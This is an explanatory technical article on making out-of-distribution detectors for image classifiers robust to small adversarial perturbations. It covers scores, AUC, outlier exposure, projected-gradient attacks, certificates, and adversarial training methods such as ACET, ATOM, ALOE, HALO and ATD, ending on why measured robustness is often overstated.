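# Certified and adversarially trained robustness of out-of-distribution detectors

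## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how small changes defeat them

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs to a machine learning system that are unlike the system's training data. An image classifier that has learned ten categories will assign one of them to any picture, because it has no output for "none of these". When the detector flags an input, the system can refuse it, pass it to a person or fall back to a safe state. Inputs of the kind the model learned to handle are called in-distribution, or normal, while those that belong to none of its classes or conditions are called outliers, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

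Detectors that work well on ordinary outliers often fail when someone alters those outliers in ways a viewer would hardly notice. Researchers have developed two kinds of defence. One trains the model on altered outliers, and the other proves, for a given outlier, that no alteration up to a certain size can raise the detector's output above a stated limit. Nearly all of this research concerns images.

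### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$, which assigns a number to every input $x$, and a threshold $\tau$. The usual rule, as stated by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, is to accept $x$ as in-distribution if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and reject it as an outlier otherwise. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more in-distribution inputs.

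The score that matters most in this field is the classifier's own confidence. A network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{Conf}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

Since the probabilities add up to one, the confidence is always at least $1/K$, which is 10% for ten classes. The exponential makes the confidence very sensitive to the logits. If nine of the ten logits are zero, the confidence is 23% when the tenth is 1, 69% when it is 3, and 94% when it is 5.

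Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a simple baseline for other methods to beat. They also showed that a high score alone does not mean an input is normal, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score is still usable because outliers tend to score lower than normal inputs. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was on average 72% confident about photographs of unrelated scenes, but a normal image scored higher than a scene in 95% of random pairs.

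That percentage of pairs is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a random normal input scores higher than a random outlier, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A deployed detector needs a threshold, which the AUC does not use. A common measure for that case is the false positive rate at 95%, which is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs.

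Suppose a detector scores twenty normal images, ten at 0.99, nine at 0.80 and one at 0.50, and five outliers at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. Pairing each normal image with each outlier gives 100 pairs. The normal image scores higher in 89 of them (50 for the images at 0.99, 36 for those at 0.80 and 3 for the one at 0.50), so the AUC is 89%. A threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal images. It also accepts one of the five outliers, the one at 0.90, so the false positive rate is 20%.

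Some papers count outliers as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. The AUC is the same under either convention.

Confidence is one of many scores a detector can use. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), lists others, such as an "energy" computed from the logits and a distance between the input's internal features and those of the training data. Detectors apply the same accept-or-reject rule to all of these scores.

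### Outlier exposure

An ordinary classifier learns nothing about outliers, so any low confidence on them is a by-product of its training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, made it an explicit aim. Their method adds a second collection of images, the training outliers, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Big].$$

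The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct class $y$ of a normal image $x$. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's output on an outlier $z$ and the uniform distribution. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, only when every class gets probability $1/K$. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.30, while an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15, so training pushes such outputs toward the uniform distribution. The original image experiments used a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives $\lambda = 1$ as the usual choice.

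For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues drew the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied set of pictures from the web, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. The average AUC on other collections of outliers rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers could also flag emojis and letters from street signs. The improvement seems to have come from the variety of the training outliers. When the researchers used noise-distorted images instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

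Outlier exposure became the standard starting point for the robust methods. Its second term penalises confidence at the training outliers but does not directly constrain confidence at nearby points.

### Perturbation balls and the attacker

To speak of "small" changes, one needs a measure of size. An image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel; a CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ of them. The perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $x$ contains every valid image within distance $\varepsilon$. Two distances are common:

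$$B_\infty(x,\varepsilon) = \{z \in [0,1]^d : \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad B_2(x,\varepsilon) = \Big\{z \in [0,1]^d : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The $l_\infty$ ball allows every value to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The $l_2$ ball limits the total Euclidean length of the change, which an attacker may spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few. Standard image files store 256 brightness levels per colour, so an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, and a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), common in research on robust classifiers, is eight. Changing all 3072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives an $l_2$ length of 0.55, but an $l_2$ limit of 0.55 would also allow a single value to move across more than half of its range.

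The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do, is then simple. The attacker starts from an outlier $x$, may move anywhere inside the ball, and looks for the point with the highest detector score:

$$\max_{z \in B(x,\varepsilon)} S(z).$$

If that point clears the threshold, the detector accepts an input it should reject. The standard search method, projected gradient descent, computes the direction in which the score rises fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. This requires access to the network's weights, which the attacker has in most evaluations. Unlike the better-known attack on a classifier, this attack aims to raise the detector's score, regardless of which class the network picks.

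An attacker can also change a normal input to lower its score until the detector flags it as an outlier. Most work on guarantees deliberately leaves this case out. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, give two reasons. First, a picture foreign to the task stays foreign after an invisible change, so a detector should still reject it, but the right answer for a slightly changed normal picture is less clear. It may still be normal if the change resembles camera noise, or it may have become so atypical that flagging it is defensible. Second, making a classifier robust around normal inputs lowers its accuracy, often by a lot, and guarding only the outliers avoids most of that loss. One certified classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues cite reached 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, compared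 with 90.1% for their own ordinarily trained network.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) reject this restriction in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*. They attacked both outliers and normal images at 8/255, a radius at which they still found no visible change in meaning. For a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with confidence as its score, the AUC was 97.5% without attack. It fell to 17.2% when they perturbed the outliers, 44.8% when they perturbed the normal images, and 0.2% when they perturbed both. Perturbing normal images was therefore also effective, though weaker in this instance. How much this matters depends on the use. A missed outlier is usually worse than a false alarm, but someone who can set off false alarms at will can also make a monitor worthless, and a guarantee around outliers does not prevent that.

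### Attack results and certificates

Nobody can compute the maximum score over a ball exactly for a network of useful size, since the ball contains far too many points to check and the score is not a simple function of them. What researchers can do is bracket it. An attack finds some point in the ball, and the score there is a lower limit on the maximum. A certificate is a proved upper limit on the score over the entire ball. If $a(z)$ is the best score an attack found around an outlier $z$, and $c(z)$ is the certified limit, then

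$$a(z) \;\le\; \max_{z' \in B(z,\varepsilon)} S(z') \;\le\; c(z).$$

A successful attack proves that the detector is vulnerable at that outlier, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A low certified limit on confidence does prove that the outlier is safe from every attack inside the ball, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For example, one of the networks trained by Bitterwolf and colleagues has a certified confidence limit of 22.7% at radius 0.01 for a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class. A high limit shows neither safety nor vulnerability, because the true maximum confidence may be far below it.

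The bracket carries over to whole test sets. Meinke and colleagues define the worst-case AUC as the chance that a random normal input outscores a random outlier after each outlier has moved to the highest-scoring point in its ball:

$$\text{worst-case AUC} = \Pr\Big[S(x) > \max_{z' \in B(z,\varepsilon)} S(z')\Big].$$

Putting $a(z)$ in place of the maximum gives the adversarial AUC; putting $c(z)$ there gives the guaranteed AUC. A normal input finds it harder to win a comparison as the outlier's score goes up. Every pair that it wins against the certified limit it therefore also wins against the true maximum, and every pair that it wins against the true maximum it also wins against the attack's result. Averaging over all pairs of the same images yields

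$$\text{guaranteed AUC} \;\le\; \text{worst-case AUC} \;\le\; \text{adversarial AUC}.$$

The order reverses for the false positive rate because the detector accepts more outliers when their scores are higher. The adversarial rate is therefore the lower, optimistic figure, and the guaranteed rate is the higher, pessimistic one.

Here are the five outliers from the earlier example, now with invented attack results and certificates. The scores of the twenty normal images and the threshold of 0.80 are unchanged.

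| Scores of the five outliers | AUC | False positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 89% | 20% |
| After an attack: 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.97 | 68% | 60% |
| Certified limits: 0.60, 0.82, 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 | 39% | 80% |

The true worst-case AUC is between 39% and 68%, and the worst-case false positive rate is either 60% or 80%. A better attack would lower the AUC's upper bound and a tighter proof would raise its lower bound. If the two bounds met, they would give the exact worst-case AUC.

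Published tables list the guaranteed AUC of a method without any proof as zero, because the only guaranteed limit on its confidence is the trivial 100%. The zero means that the method has no certificate, not that it was measured to be weak. The usual AUC formula counts a tie as half a win, which would give 50% to a useless classifier that assigns 10% probability to every class on every input. Bitterwolf and colleagues also define a conservative AUC in which ties count for nothing, and they checked that the two versions agree for all the models they report.

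### The image collections

The experiments draw on a fairly small stock of datasets, most of them much older than the detectors.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | Normal data |
| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothing | Test outliers for MNIST |
| EMNIST Letters | Handwritten letters | Test outliers for MNIST |
| SVHN | Small colour photographs of house numbers | Normal data, or test outliers for CIFAR |
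| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks | Normal data |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format with 100 other classes | Normal data, or test outliers for CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced photographs in 200 classes | Test outliers |
| LSUN Classroom | Photographs of classrooms | Test outliers |
| Places365 | Photographs of 365 kinds of scene | Test outliers |
| Textures | Photographs of surfaces and patterns | Test outliers |
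| Uniform and smooth noise | Random pixel values, raw or blurred | Test outliers |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Web pictures; its creators withdrew it over offensive labels | Training outliers in earlier work |
| OpenImages | A large collection of everyday photographs | Training outliers since the withdrawal |
| ImageNet | A very large collection of labelled photographs | Normal data |
| Restricted ImageNet | ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal | Normal data, with the rest of ImageNet as training outliers |
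| Flowers, FGVC Aircraft, Stanford Cars | Photographs of one kind of object each | Test outliers for Restricted ImageNet |

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, sorts outliers by difficulty. Near outliers differ from the normal data mainly in meaning, as CIFAR-100 images do from CIFAR-10 images. Far outliers, such as MNIST digits shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, also look different and are usually easier to detect.

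### What a small change does to a trained detector

In 2020 Bitterwolf and colleagues tested outlier exposure against an attack. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers, separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 92.4%. When an attack could change each value of the CIFAR-100 images by at most 0.01, the AUC dropped to 11.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In 89% of pairs, the altered outlier now scored at least as high as the genuine CIFAR-10 image. For house numbers from SVHN, which look nothing like the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the AUC fell from 97.6% to 3.7%. Only uniform noise remained partly detectable, with its AUC falling from 98.7% to 75.7%.

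The same experiments included a plain classifier trained without outliers. Its AUC on CIFAR-100 was lower on clean images, at 84.3%, but under attack it fell to 13.0%, slightly above that of the network with outlier exposure, so the extra training no longer gave any benefit. A more accurate network that Meinke and colleagues later trained with the same outliers was also vulnerable. Its AUC fell from 96.1% on clean CIFAR-100 images to 6.0% under their attacks at the same radius of 0.01. The figures under attack are adversarial AUCs, so the true worst case can only be lower.

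Detection on CIFAR-10 works well when there is no attacker. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) builds an ensemble from an already trained network and reaches an AUC of 91.6% on near outliers and 95.1% on far ones. In the paper that introduces ROSS, a defence based on random noise, Stoica and colleagues measured plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 under attacks on the outliers, averaging over their outlier collections. At a radius of 2/255 the AUC was 57.8%, barely better than guessing. It fell to 25.1% at 4/255 and to 3.76% at 8/255, where the false positive rate was 99.99%. The energy score did about as badly, with an AUC of 3.24% at 8/255. Attacking the normal images instead did less damage at that radius, leaving confidence with an AUC of 27.9%.

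A low score on one outlier does not guarantee a low score on the inputs near it. Outlier exposure lowers confidence at millions of outliers but not in the space between them, so an attacker needs only one nearby input where confidence is still high.

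## Training detectors on adversarially perturbed outliers

The simplest way to extend outlier exposure to the space around each outlier is to search that space during training for an input on which the network is very confident. Training then lowers the network's confidence on that input instead of on the original outlier. This applies adversarial training, the standard empirical defence for image classifiers, to outliers. These methods differ mainly in which inputs they perturb and where their outliers come from.

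### One training step

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, introduced the method as adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{u \in B_\infty(z,\varepsilon)} \log \mathrm{Conf}(u)\Big].$$

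The first term is the usual classification loss on normal images. The second is the logarithm of the highest confidence anywhere in the ball around an outlier $z$. Training therefore searches the ball for the image that gives the highest confidence, then adjusts the network's weights to lower that confidence.

Each step starts with a batch that is half normal images and half outliers. For each outlier, projected gradient ascent starts at or near $z$ and repeats

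$$u_{t+1} = \Pi\big(u_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_u \log \mathrm{Conf}(u_t)\big).$$

This is the standard gradient attack, run on every training outlier. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so each step moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient by exactly $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ then clips the result to the ball and the valid range. With a radius of 0.01, a value that starts at 0.500 stays between 0.490 and 0.510, and one that starts at 0.995 cannot exceed 1. Hein and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.0075, which add up to their radius of 0.3.

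The second half of the step uses the resulting image $u^\star$ as an ordinary training example. The optimiser holds $u^\star$ fixed and uses the gradient of the total loss to update the weights so that the confidence at $u^\star$ falls. The next batch contains new outliers, and the network has changed slightly, so the search starts over.

Later versions replace $\log \mathrm{Conf}(u)$ with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, the loss that outlier exposure uses. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this improved the results. A likely reason is that, although both losses reach their minimum at uniform probabilities, the log-confidence has small gradients on the most confident outliers, which need the most correction. For example, a ten-class network with one logit at 5 and the rest at 0 has a confidence of 94%. The derivative of the log-confidence with respect to the top logit is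 then $1 - 0.94 = 0.06$, while that of the cross-entropy is $0.94 - 0.10 = 0.84$.

The search accounts for most of the computation during training. Each ascent step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training pass. For one normal image and one outlier, plain outlier exposure requires two such passes, while ACET with 40 search steps requires 42, or 21 times as many.

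### From noise to natural images

Hein and colleagues trained the first ACET networks with only noise as outliers. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels and half were random values, and all were blurred and stretched to full contrast. Noise almost never resembles a real class, even after a large perturbation, so they could use a radius of 0.3, which lets every pixel value change by up to 30% of its range.

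Within that setting, ACET worked very well. Comparing it with a network trained on the same noise without perturbations isolates the effect of the inner search. On CIFAR-10, that network's average confidence on new noise images was 10.0%, the lowest possible value, but a 200-step attack raised it to 98.5% and reduced the AUC from 100% to 3.2%. Under the same attack, ACET had an average confidence of 11.2% and an AUC of 99.9%. Its classification error was 8.4%, no worse than the 8.9% of an ordinary network.

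The benefit did not carry over to photographs that resemble the training data. The noise-trained ACET network separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 85.2%, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary network. These photographs were unperturbed, and the study's attacks on outliers covered only noise.

Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained ACET with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers and reported much better results than when the outliers were noise. They also used smaller radii for the harder datasets (0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10). The table gives the AUC before and after their attacks, which ran for 500 steps from five starting points and also reused images that had succeeded against other networks.

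| Normal data and radius | Test outliers | Outlier exposure: clean, attacked | ACET: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST | 99.9%, 76.8% | 100.0%, 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EMNIST Letters | 92.7%, 50.9% | 95.9%, 61.5% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 100.0%, 60.2% | 100.0%, 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 92.4%, 11.0% | 90.7%, 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | SVHN | 97.6%, 3.7% | 96.6%, 88.0% |

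None of the test datasets was used as a source of training outliers, so the protection extends to outliers the network has not seen. It is weakest for outliers most like the normal data. ACET's average confidence on clean handwritten letters was still 75.0%, though its AUC looked good because its confidence on digits was even higher.

Hein and colleagues pointed out that if the outliers overlap with the normal data, the inner search may end on a normal image, and training then lowers the confidence where it should be high. The chance of this is close to zero with noise, but not with web pictures. Even after the CIFAR images themselves were removed, Bitterwolf and colleagues still found pictures of CIFAR-10 classes among the training outliers.

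### Mining the informative outliers

Among tens of millions of web pictures, there are many outliers that the network learns little from because it already rejects them easily. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore selects outliers before perturbing them. Its network has an extra class for outliers, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has eleven outputs. The detector rejects an input when the probability of the extra class reaches a threshold, and an attacker therefore tries to lower that probability.

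Before each pass over the training data, ATOM draws 400,000 random pictures from the outlier collection and sorts them by this probability, starting with those the network scores as most normal. It skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000 pictures. For CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.125, so training leaves out the 50,000 most normal-looking pictures, many of which may belong to a CIFAR-10 class, and the 250,000 easiest outliers. For CIFAR-100, which has a broader range of classes, $q$ is 0.5. Gradient search then perturbs half of the outliers in each batch.

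Averaged over six collections of test outliers for CIFAR-10, the results show what each component contributes. The false positive rates are those at 95%.

| Training | Clean: AUC, false positive rate | Attacked outliers: AUC, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.8%, 3.7% | 0.3%, 99.9% |
| Mining without perturbation | 99.3%, 1.9% | 1.2%, 99.9% |
| Perturbation without mining | 99.1%, 2.7% | 68.6%, 44.3% |
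| ATOM | 99.2%, 1.7% | 88.9%, 20.6% |

Mining alone does not protect against the attack, but it more than halves the false positive rate that remains after adversarial training. With $q = 0$, where training includes the pictures most likely to be mislabelled normal images, the AUC under attack falls to 73.1%. But $q = 0$ is the best choice for SVHN, where the web pictures contain hardly any house numbers.

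The same experiments included a milder attack, in which Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each outlier with common corruptions, such as those caused by weather or a poor camera, and kept the one the detector scored as most normal. ATOM accepted 25.3% of these outliers. With mining alone the figure was 30.6%, and with perturbation alone it was 42.3%, so most of this protection came from the selection of outliers. On CIFAR-100, however, ATOM accepted 93.2% of them.

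A theorem supports the idea in a simplified setting, where normal inputs come from one Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a sphere. The parameter $\gamma$ measures the gap between normal inputs and outliers. Up to constants and logarithms, placing the sphere well takes $d/\gamma^2$ normal examples without outliers, but only $d/\gamma^4$ with well-chosen outliers. If $\gamma = d^{1/8}$, these become $d^{3/4}$ and $\sqrt{d}$, or about 410 and 55 for the 3072 values of a CIFAR image. In its general form, the theorem needs the number of outliers to grow exponentially with $\gamma^4$, which equals $\sqrt{d}$ in this example. Far fewer suffice if the useful outliers surround the normal data evenly.

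### Perturbing normal inputs as well

ACET and ATOM give no protection against attacks on normal images. Much the same team took up this case in ALOE (Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*), which perturbs both kinds of input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{u\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)} -\log p_y(u)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{u\in B_\infty(z,\varepsilon)} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u)\Big].$$

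The second term is the ACET idea with the uniform cross-entropy. The first is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, which does not quite match the attack on the detector. Training searches for a perturbation that makes the correct class unlikely, and one that produces a confident wrong answer does this well. An attacker who wants the detector to reject the image instead needs a flat set of probabilities. The two searches partly overlap because both lower the probability of the correct class.

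Chen and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, using attacks of radius 1/255, a single brightness level. These attacks raised the false positive rate of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 by 95.5 percentage points. ALOE improved on earlier detectors' AUC under attack by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. It also did better than two reduced versions, one that perturbed the normal images and used no outliers, and one that added unperturbed outliers.

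A problem with the ALOE objective is that the network sees only perturbed inputs, so nothing in the loss directly rewards good performance on clean ones. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, address this with a method from classifier training called TRADES, whose loss for a normal image is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{u\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

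The first term depends only on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to penalise any change in the output when the image is perturbed within the ball. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms. HALO extends this separation to detection by attacking both normal images and outliers.

HALO also borrows a "helper" term. HALO doubles the perturbation that the search found and trains the network to give the resulting image the label that a non-robust network assigns to the image with the original perturbation. This discourages the network from keeping its output constant far beyond the radius, which would lower accuracy for no benefit. On the OpenOOD collections, HALO's average AUC exceeded that of the next best method by 3.2 points on clean images, 6.8 with attacked outliers, 9.0 with attacked normal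 images and 5.4 with both attacked. The comparison included ALOE and the discriminator method described next.

### Generated outliers and a separate discriminator

Any fixed collection of outliers leaves gaps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when its training outliers resemble those it will meet, and they fill some of the gaps with artificial outliers. Their method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), has three parts. A robustly trained classifier without its last layer turns an image into a list of features $h(x)$. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $v$ into artificial features. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a set of features comes from a normal image, and this probability is the detector score. The objective is

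$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \min_{u\in B(x,\varepsilon)} D(h(u))\Big] + a\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{u\in B(z,\varepsilon)} D(h(u))\big)\Big] + (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1-D(G(v)))\big].$$

The first two terms push the discriminator's output up on the worst-case perturbed version of each normal image and down on that of each real outlier. The third pushes it down on the generated features, while the generator is trained to push it up. The weight $a$ is 0.5. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not perturb the generated features because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, and they found that attacking these features made detection worse.

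The real training outliers were pictures of food, and the test outliers came from eight other collections, including digits, scenes, birds and flowers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and an attack radius of 8/255, the AUC was 94.3% on clean images, 86.2% when only the outliers were attacked, 83.7% when only the normal images were attacked and 69.3% when both were. With CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 87.7%, 73.9%, 73.4% and 55.3%. Most of the robustness depends on the underlying classifier. Replacing it with one that had standard training lowered the AUC on attacked CIFAR-10 outliers from 86.2% to 14.7%. Keeping the robust classifier but training the discriminator without attacks lowered it only to 72.0%.

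They also drew the decision boundaries for a two-dimensional toy problem. Attacking only the outliers pulled the boundary closer to the normal data, while attacking only the normal data pushed it outward. The two aims conflict wherever normal data and outliers lie close together, regardless of which outliers are chosen.

Later methods rely more heavily on synthetic outliers. RODEO creates them as images with a text-to-image model, and AROS creates them in feature space. Generating varied, realistic images takes far more computation than sampling feature vectors, but training can then perturb the pixels of those images, as an attacker would. This isn't possible with generated feature vectors because they have no corresponding images. Other researchers have used pretrained models that link images with text to supplement the training outliers.

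### Training without outliers

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train their detector without outliers. Their network maps images into two curved spaces, the surface of a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and training draws images of the same class together in each. The detector flags a new image as an outlier if it is far from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images.

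To make the detector robust, training perturbs the normal images with an attack called Jitter. It also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which finds the small change to the *weights* that would raise the loss most, then computes the update at the changed weights. This steers training toward weights around which the loss stays low. Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training otherwise leads to sharp, irregular loss surfaces on which training converges badly.

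With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the method had an AUC of 95.8% and a false positive rate of 22.5% on clean images. Averaged over the clean condition and five attacks at 8/255, its AUC was 94.8% and its false positive rate was 27.7%, compared with 87.4% and 42.6% for ATD. Removing the sharpness term that gives the method its name lowered the average AUC only slightly, to 94.5%, but raised the false positive rate to 32.4%. Removing the perturbed training images lowered the average AUC to 80.4%.

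There are good reasons to doubt that these attacks measure robustness at 8/255. A version of the network trained without any defence averaged 90.2%, beating ATD. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the defended detector scored higher under a ten-step gradient attack (88.1%) than on clean images (87.3%). On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack did more damage than the ten-step one. Attacks that really optimised against the detector's score should not produce this pattern, so its true worst-case performance is probably much lower.

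### Which scores can be compared

Each method looks best in its own paper, partly because each paper uses a different test, so the three methods cannot be ranked from these numbers. ACET's 74.5% is for a radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-100 images, which are close to the normal data. ATD's 86.2% is for a radius three times as large, but it is an average over outliers that are mostly easier to recognise. ALOE's headline gains are for a radius less than half of ACET's.

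Comparisons within a paper are more informative. ATOM's gain from mining is a fair result because the network, the outlier collection and the attack stayed the same. The evaluation by Azizmalayeri and colleagues is the most useful for comparing methods. They attacked several detectors at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same test outliers. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Training | Perturbed in training | Clean | Outliers attacked | Normal images attacked | Both attacked |
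|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no outliers | Normal images | 73.5 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 17.4 |
| The same with clean outliers | Normal images | 78.0 | 52.7 | 54.4 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | Both | 84.3 | 53.8 | 66.4 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | Outliers | 98.3 | 44.7 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| ATD | Both | 94.3 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 69.3 |

On attacked outliers, ALOE is barely better than guessing, and ATOM scores half the 88.9% reported in its own paper. This is one of several cases where a later attack lowered a published score. ATD does much better, even though it faced 100 attack steps and the first three methods faced only ten. However, ATD's designers ran the test. The first three rows also all use confidence as the score, which is not always the best choice. For another robust classifier, trained only on normal images, replacing confidence with OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits, raised the AUC on attacked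 outliers from 54.8% to 64.8%, higher than ALOE's result with confidence.

The results also depend on the attack radius. At 4/255, ATD's AUC with both kinds of input attacked rose from 69.3% to 88.3%, while ALOE's rose only from 28.7% to 37.3%.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Training on perturbed outliers has little effect on classification accuracy. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, ACET classified 89.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 90.7% for outlier exposure and 90.1% for an ordinary network. On SVHN, ACET reached 96.0% and the other two 95.5%, and on MNIST all three reached 99.4%. Detection of unperturbed CIFAR-100 images also worsened only slightly, by 1.7 points of AUC. The classification term uses only clean normal images, so it does not penalize the network for relying on features that are useful but fragile.

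The larger losses in performance seem to come from perturbing normal images. In the table above, ATOM, which does not perturb them, has a clean AUC of 98.3%, compared with 84.3% for ALOE, which does. ATD avoids much of this loss in detection by using a separate discriminator to detect outliers, but its classifier still loses accuracy in exchange for robustness. It correctly classified 84.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the attack targeted the detector, and 62.2% when the attack targeted the classification.

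Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They compared 56 versions of one network design, all trained on ImageNet, using 21 detectors and eight sets of unperturbed outliers. The versions adversarially trained on normal images were less accurate than the standard one and, on average, detected outliers less well. None of them had seen outliers in training, so the result concerns only the half of ALOE that applies adversarial training to normal images. It suggests that robustness to attacks on the classifier does not generally improve detection and may make it worse.

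ATOM's mining takes little compute compared with the search for perturbations, because scoring an image takes one forward pass. ATD also limits compute, since it adversarially trains the discriminator and leaves the large feature network unchanged. On one consumer graphics card, the feature network took about nine hours to train and the discriminator five.

### No upper limit on the score

None of this training yields a certificate. The objective contains the true maximum confidence over the ball, but training uses the confidence at the point the search finds. That value is only a lower bound on the maximum, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce the maximum. If the search around an outlier finds a confidence of 30% while another point in the ball has 95%, the update corrects the first point and may leave the second unchanged. Repeating this over millions of outliers makes such gaps rarer,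 which explains the good results under attack, but does not rule them out.

The objective can even reward a network for making the adversarial search fail. The loss on an outlier falls when confidence is low throughout its ball, but it also falls when the network becomes so flat or irregular near the outlier that the gradient no longer guides the search to high-confidence points. The two cases look the same during training and in a later test that uses the same kind of search.

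## Why measured robustness is often overstated

Later tests of ATOM and ACET found many high-confidence points near outliers that the original attacks had missed.

### Flat regions around outliers

A gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient. There usually is one around an in-distribution image, because an accurate classifier has to respond to the features that separate the classes. Around an outlier, training pushes the network toward the same uniform output everywhere, so the gradient shrinks as training succeeds.

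The gradient of the score can even be exactly zero. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. While $a$ is negative, small changes to the input leave the output at zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that near an outlier this can happen to every neuron in a layer at once, which makes the gradient zero.

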